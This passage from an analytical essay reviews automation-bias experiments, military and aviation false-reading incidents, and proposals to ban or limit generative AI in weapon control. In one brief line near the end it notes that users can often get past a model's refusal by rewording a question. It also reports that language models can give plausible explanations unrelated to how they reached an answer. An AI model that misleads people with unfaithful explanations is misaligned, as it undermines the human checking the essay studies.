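| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's answer | Yes, generative | The original intelligence data | Not public, but more than seconds | Officials, shortly before the boarding |
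| Minab school, 2026 | An outdated database entry | Yes, but nothing public suggests it invented the target | A 2019 remark and satellite images | Years | Nobody, because the remark was in an unconnected tool |
| A320, 2025 | Possibly a flight-control computer | No | Not public | Seconds | The autopilot corrected the descent |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and a belief that all friendly aircraft had landed | No | Friendly symbols for the jets | A few minutes at most | A lawyer, after the first shot |
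| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One false sensor reading | No | The second sensor | Seconds for each correction | Nobody in time |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | A faulty air-data unit | No | Two working sensors | Seconds | Nobody before the first pitch-down |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Classification rules that were too broad | No | The wider air picture, which the battery could not receive | About a minute | Nobody |
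| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A warning system's misclassification | No | Norway's notice and the rocket's path | Minutes | Officers who followed the path |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew's misreading of a code and an altitude | No | The ship's own altitude data | Under four minutes | Nobody on board, though another captain judged the aircraft harmless |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | No | No visual confirmation | Minutes | Petrov |
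| American missile warnings, 1979 and 1980 | Test data and a failed chip | No | Radars and satellites that had detected no launch | Minutes | Duty officers who checked the sensors |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The operators' reading of a light and a water level | No | A hot drain pipe and falling pressure | Over two hours | The crew, possibly prompted by a newcomer |

### Evidence that did not reach the decision

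Nearly every case includes evidence against the false reading, partly because investigators can call a reading false only after they have found such evidence. Any list of known errors will therefore show the same pattern, but this doesn't mean the evidence was easy to find at the time.

It is more useful to compare the cases by whether the evidence arrived in time. American duty officers could get sensor data by a route that bypassed the faulty computers, and the officials who stopped the boarding reportedly went back to the original intelligence. The analyst's remark about Minab and the data from the 737 MAX's second sensor had no such route. A data link could have helped in both cases.

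The crews on the USS Vincennes and at Three Mile Island had the correct numbers but interpreted them to fit a belief they had already formed, so another data link would probably have added little.

The nuclear false alarms all ended harmlessly, but one that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to investigate it. These harmless outcomes are therefore weak evidence of how reliably officers would catch the next false alarm.

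The cases also differ in how much time people had to catch the error, which limits the remedies that can work. An airliner can pitch down in seconds, too quickly for anyone to consult an archive, so the protection has to be in the software. Staff at Minab had years to look at a photograph, so a human check was possible there.

Measured values are easier to check than written claims. Software on the A330 compared three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. A claim that a ship is carrying nuclear components has no second instrument reading to compare it with, so someone has to find and read the document behind it.

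The fields differ even more in how much feedback they get. Airlines fly millions of hours, record what happens and report faults, so Airbus could find one bad rule and remove it from a whole fleet. Nuclear warning officers have seen false alarms but never a nuclear attack, so they can't learn from experience how the two differ. Intelligence analysts may never find out whether a report was right. These fields can't simply copy aviation's methods, because those methods depend on data the fields don't have.

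### How well people check a machine

A person could have stopped the action in most of these cases, and requiring human approval is still the usual remedy. Kroll and Berzins object in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Naval Postgraduate School, 2022) that this remedy discounts a large literature on why human supervisors fail. Supervisors may misunderstand what mode the system is in, come to depend on it, tire of its alarms or lose skills they no longer practice. Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable, but only by people who know how they arise in each type of system.

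The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began measuring automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions.

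The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
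| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The report gives errors for the two middle rows. The last figure in the third row follows from the unaided group's total.)

The aid raised overall accuracy, so a developer who reported only the total could truthfully call it an improvement. It produced about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events but about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid does more harm than good if an error on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error, and shooting down an airliner is far more harmful than responding slowly to a routine track.

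Low trust in a system doesn't guarantee that people will check it. The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but still followed nearly two-thirds of its false instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

A second experiment tested obvious remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, some had been told in training that they must verify, and others had learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes.

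Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a detectable difference to either kind of error, and being told to verify didn't help significantly. Learning about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, a substantial effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But the trained students still followed 43% of the false instructions, and they overlooked unannounced events as often as everyone else.

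The result for pairs needs some caution because the second student was also doing multiplication problems, and with 48 crews of each size the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it counts against the idea that a countersignature makes a decision safe.

The students had only ten minutes of practice and their mistakes put no lives at risk, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerized displays. In a simulator, the pilots flew scenarios in which the automation failed or gave a false warning. They missed about 55% of the failures that affected the flight. Some later remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes reported a descent that the data did not show.

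In the experiment, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that making officers sign for a decision will make them examine it.

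In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then gave some of them advice from a person or an AI system and let them change their answers. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most.

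This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make users more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning them to training, so people who had sought out AI may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, while radar operators have more training, much less time and far more at stake.

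Few experiments have tested professionals with false advice from a language model. One of the best is a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in which 44 physicians diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had completed AI training that covered how to evaluate such output. The researchers planted errors in the advice given to half of the physicians. That group scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group given correct advice.

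The trial shows that false advice could still mislead physicians who had AI training. It doesn't show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. The physicians also worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine a patient as an independent check. Outside experiments, the harm from automation bias has ranged from false legal accusations to deaths, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

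### Which interface practices help

The students in Skitka's experiment could see the correct gauges beside the false instruction, but they usually followed the instruction. Displaying raw data is therefore not enough. How the system uses its own interpretation also matters.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two kinds of decision aid in a simulator study of ice forming on aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped. Pilots given inaccurate information performed worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands.

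Nine pilots per group is a small sample, but the result fits the cases. A display showing "No IFF reply; receiver faulty since 21:00" instead of "HOSTILE" would have left Gettysburg's crew to decide for themselves what the contact was. Deciding takes time, though, and a crew with ten seconds left may need an instruction.

A related experiment provides good support for stating uncertainty. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence in each situation, updated as they flew. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to change their response to the ice when their first one was not working.

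Displaying a confidence figure helps only if the figure is informative, which it was not in the earlier examples of the runway at dusk and the front company. Developers need to test the stated confidence under the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail, or the display could increase trust under those same conditions.

Asking people for their judgment before showing them the machine's may keep the two independent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of slowing people down with 199 online participants. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice with these methods than when they were only given an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a busy unit might well switch them off.

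An experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists was less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had them read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own answers first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an operator working alone answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and the system will be right on 19 of those. An operator who always keeps their own answer will do worse than the system alone. But the disagreements include four of the system's five errors, so an operator who checks all 23 questions against a third source, such as the original intercept, can find most of the errors.

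Recording a judgment first is therefore mainly useful for deciding what needs another check. The unit needs the time and a source for that check, and a disagreement has to stop the action until someone has completed the check.

Explanations have the weakest record of these practices. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and did not make the team more accurate than the advice alone did. The participants were online workers, so experts might use explanations better.

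*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models can also justify an answer with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how they reached it. An explanation that the pumps are for enrichment "because of the buyer's history" may make a false claim more convincing. A link to the exact line in the manifest is more useful because the reader can check whether the claim is there. Attaching provenance to each claim serves the same purpose.

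Drills with planted errors do better, though the evidence for them is limited. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 participants on a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The researchers concluded that such training reduces misuse of the aid, but that some people may still follow a false diagnosis.

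The experiment didn't test how long the effect lasts in a control room where the aid is right for months. A unit would probably have to keep planting errors during ordinary work, remove each one before anyone could act on it, and record how many the staff caught. Commanders could also use this record to measure how carefully staff check the aid's answers.

The evidence favors training people on actual failures, displays that show the situation but not what to do about it, and confidence figures that developers have tested. Little evidence supports reminders to verify or a second signature. All the studies with pilots used conventional automation or a neural network with a narrow kind of output. A language model can be wrong about anything it mentions, so its errors are harder to anticipate in a drill.

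### Whether to bar generative AI

If people are unreliable checkers, one response is to keep the least predictable systems away from dangerous decisions. Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues for this in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The paper proposes barring generative AI from influencing the control, supervision or direction of any weapon, and extends the argument to every safety-critical system. The ban would last until researchers could reliably predict hallucinations and developers had access to realistic test sites.

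Her strongest argument is that nobody can yet predict which sentences a language model will invent. Engineers can design around a fault if they know when it occurs. If a self-driving car's vision system tended to detect nonexistent objects in tunnels because of shadows, for example, brighter headlights might help. Because a language model's errors can't be predicted this way, a person has to check every sentence. Frequent false output overloads that person, and an overloaded person under time pressure tends to accept whatever the system recommends. Human approval then fails in the same conditions for which the military wants the system.

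The experiments above support the last part of this argument. Her evidence on error rates is older. It includes rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, and the 33% to 79% that OpenAI reported for models new in 2025. On the recall test described earlier, current models range from 4% to nearly 70%, though that test counts errors differently. Her argument would still partly hold if rates were lower, because a tired reader may find one unpredictable error among 100 correct statements harder to catch than one among three.

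Cummings also draws on American crash reports for self-driving cars, in which cars that braked for objects that were not there caused about twice as many crashes as cars that missed real ones. These cars show how learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, but a vision system's error rate does not predict how often a chatbot will invent cargo.

She acknowledges the main counterargument, that learned systems can't mature without real-world experience. Developers discovered how common phantom braking was only after cars were on the road. In response, she proposes a national research program on hallucination and physical test ranges where systems can face difficult conditions without endangering the public. Test ranges would work better for a drone than for an intelligence chatbot, because the difficult conditions for a chatbot are ambiguous documents and hurried analysts.

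Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown and New York University would limit the use of language models for decision support rather than ban it. They accept a use if its tasks are defined and developers have tested the model on them. They say commanders should ask what the system is for, whether its data can support its conclusions, and how its operators understand the output. A tool that calculates what a sniper could see from a hilltop easily meets these conditions. An all-purpose "battle buddy" that analyzes intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to drones does not, because nobody can test every task a user might give it.

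The best argument for this position is that the risk depends on the task. When a model finds the right page of a manual, the reader has the original text to rely on, but when it names a target, the reader has only the model's claim. Banning both uses would prevent the dangerous one at the expense of the useful one. It could also push staff towards unofficial tools, which are harder to monitor.

Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders set conditions for using a system and withdraw it when those conditions change, much as a ship moves between "weapons free" and "weapons tight". Operators would have to qualify on each system, and their units would need regular certification. Each unit would have an AI safety officer, who would record incidents and share them with developers and other users. These reports would begin to give intelligence work the feedback it lacks.

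All five recommendations depend on people, however, and *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* reports no trial of whether they reduce errors. They are plausible because militaries already manage weapons and flight safety in similar ways. But militaries can relax such limits when they are most needed. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used its AI targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. A source said of the targets, "We didn't go through them one by one."

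The ship report is a difficult case for both sides. Cummings's argument about time pressure is weakest there, because a decision about a cargo ship can wait, yet the hallucination still got through. A ban on generative AI in weapon control might not have covered the case either, because the chatbot controlled no weapon and the false claim reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report. To cover it, a ban would have to extend to any text that could lead to the use of force, a much larger category that is harder to police.

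Limits on scope would have covered the analyst's question if they had existed and the analyst had obeyed them. Such limits are easy to ignore with a general chatbot, because an analyst can ask it to identify a crate's contents in the same window used to correct grammar. Software could enforce part of the limit by refusing to identify cargo, but a user can often get around that by rewording the question. A rule that a named analyst must open the source for each claim before the claim goes into a report would apply however the model was used. It would also slow the work, and speed is part of what makes the tools attractive.

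Neither approach would have corrected the Minab record, which a person had entered. Barring generative AI from targeting might have slowed preparation of the target list, leaving more time for review. It could equally have given the same staff more work and left the false label in place.

### Human approval before Congress

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN revealed the ship report, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but no current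 military operator or software supplier. The experiments are better evidence for the same point than this testimony, which is expert argument.

Cummings and Probasco et al. would probably both agree with the witnesses that approval alone is inadequate. They differ on whether training, testing and limits can make it adequate before anyone can predict hallucinations. The experiments don't settle this, but they show that training can reduce errors by a third. That supports limits where a remaining error would do little harm or could be reversed, and a ban where one error could kill hundreds of people.

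Limits also need an institution to enforce them. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that the Democratic lawmakers who asked for an investigation in September were concerned that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of effective governance. The GAO's survey of ten military AI projects gives that concern some support.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, may change. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). He said the policy needs to be revised more often and spoke of different levels of risk, which could mean stricter rules for some systems and looser ones for others. The directive covers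 autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so an analyst's chatbot will remain outside it unless the revision widens its scope.
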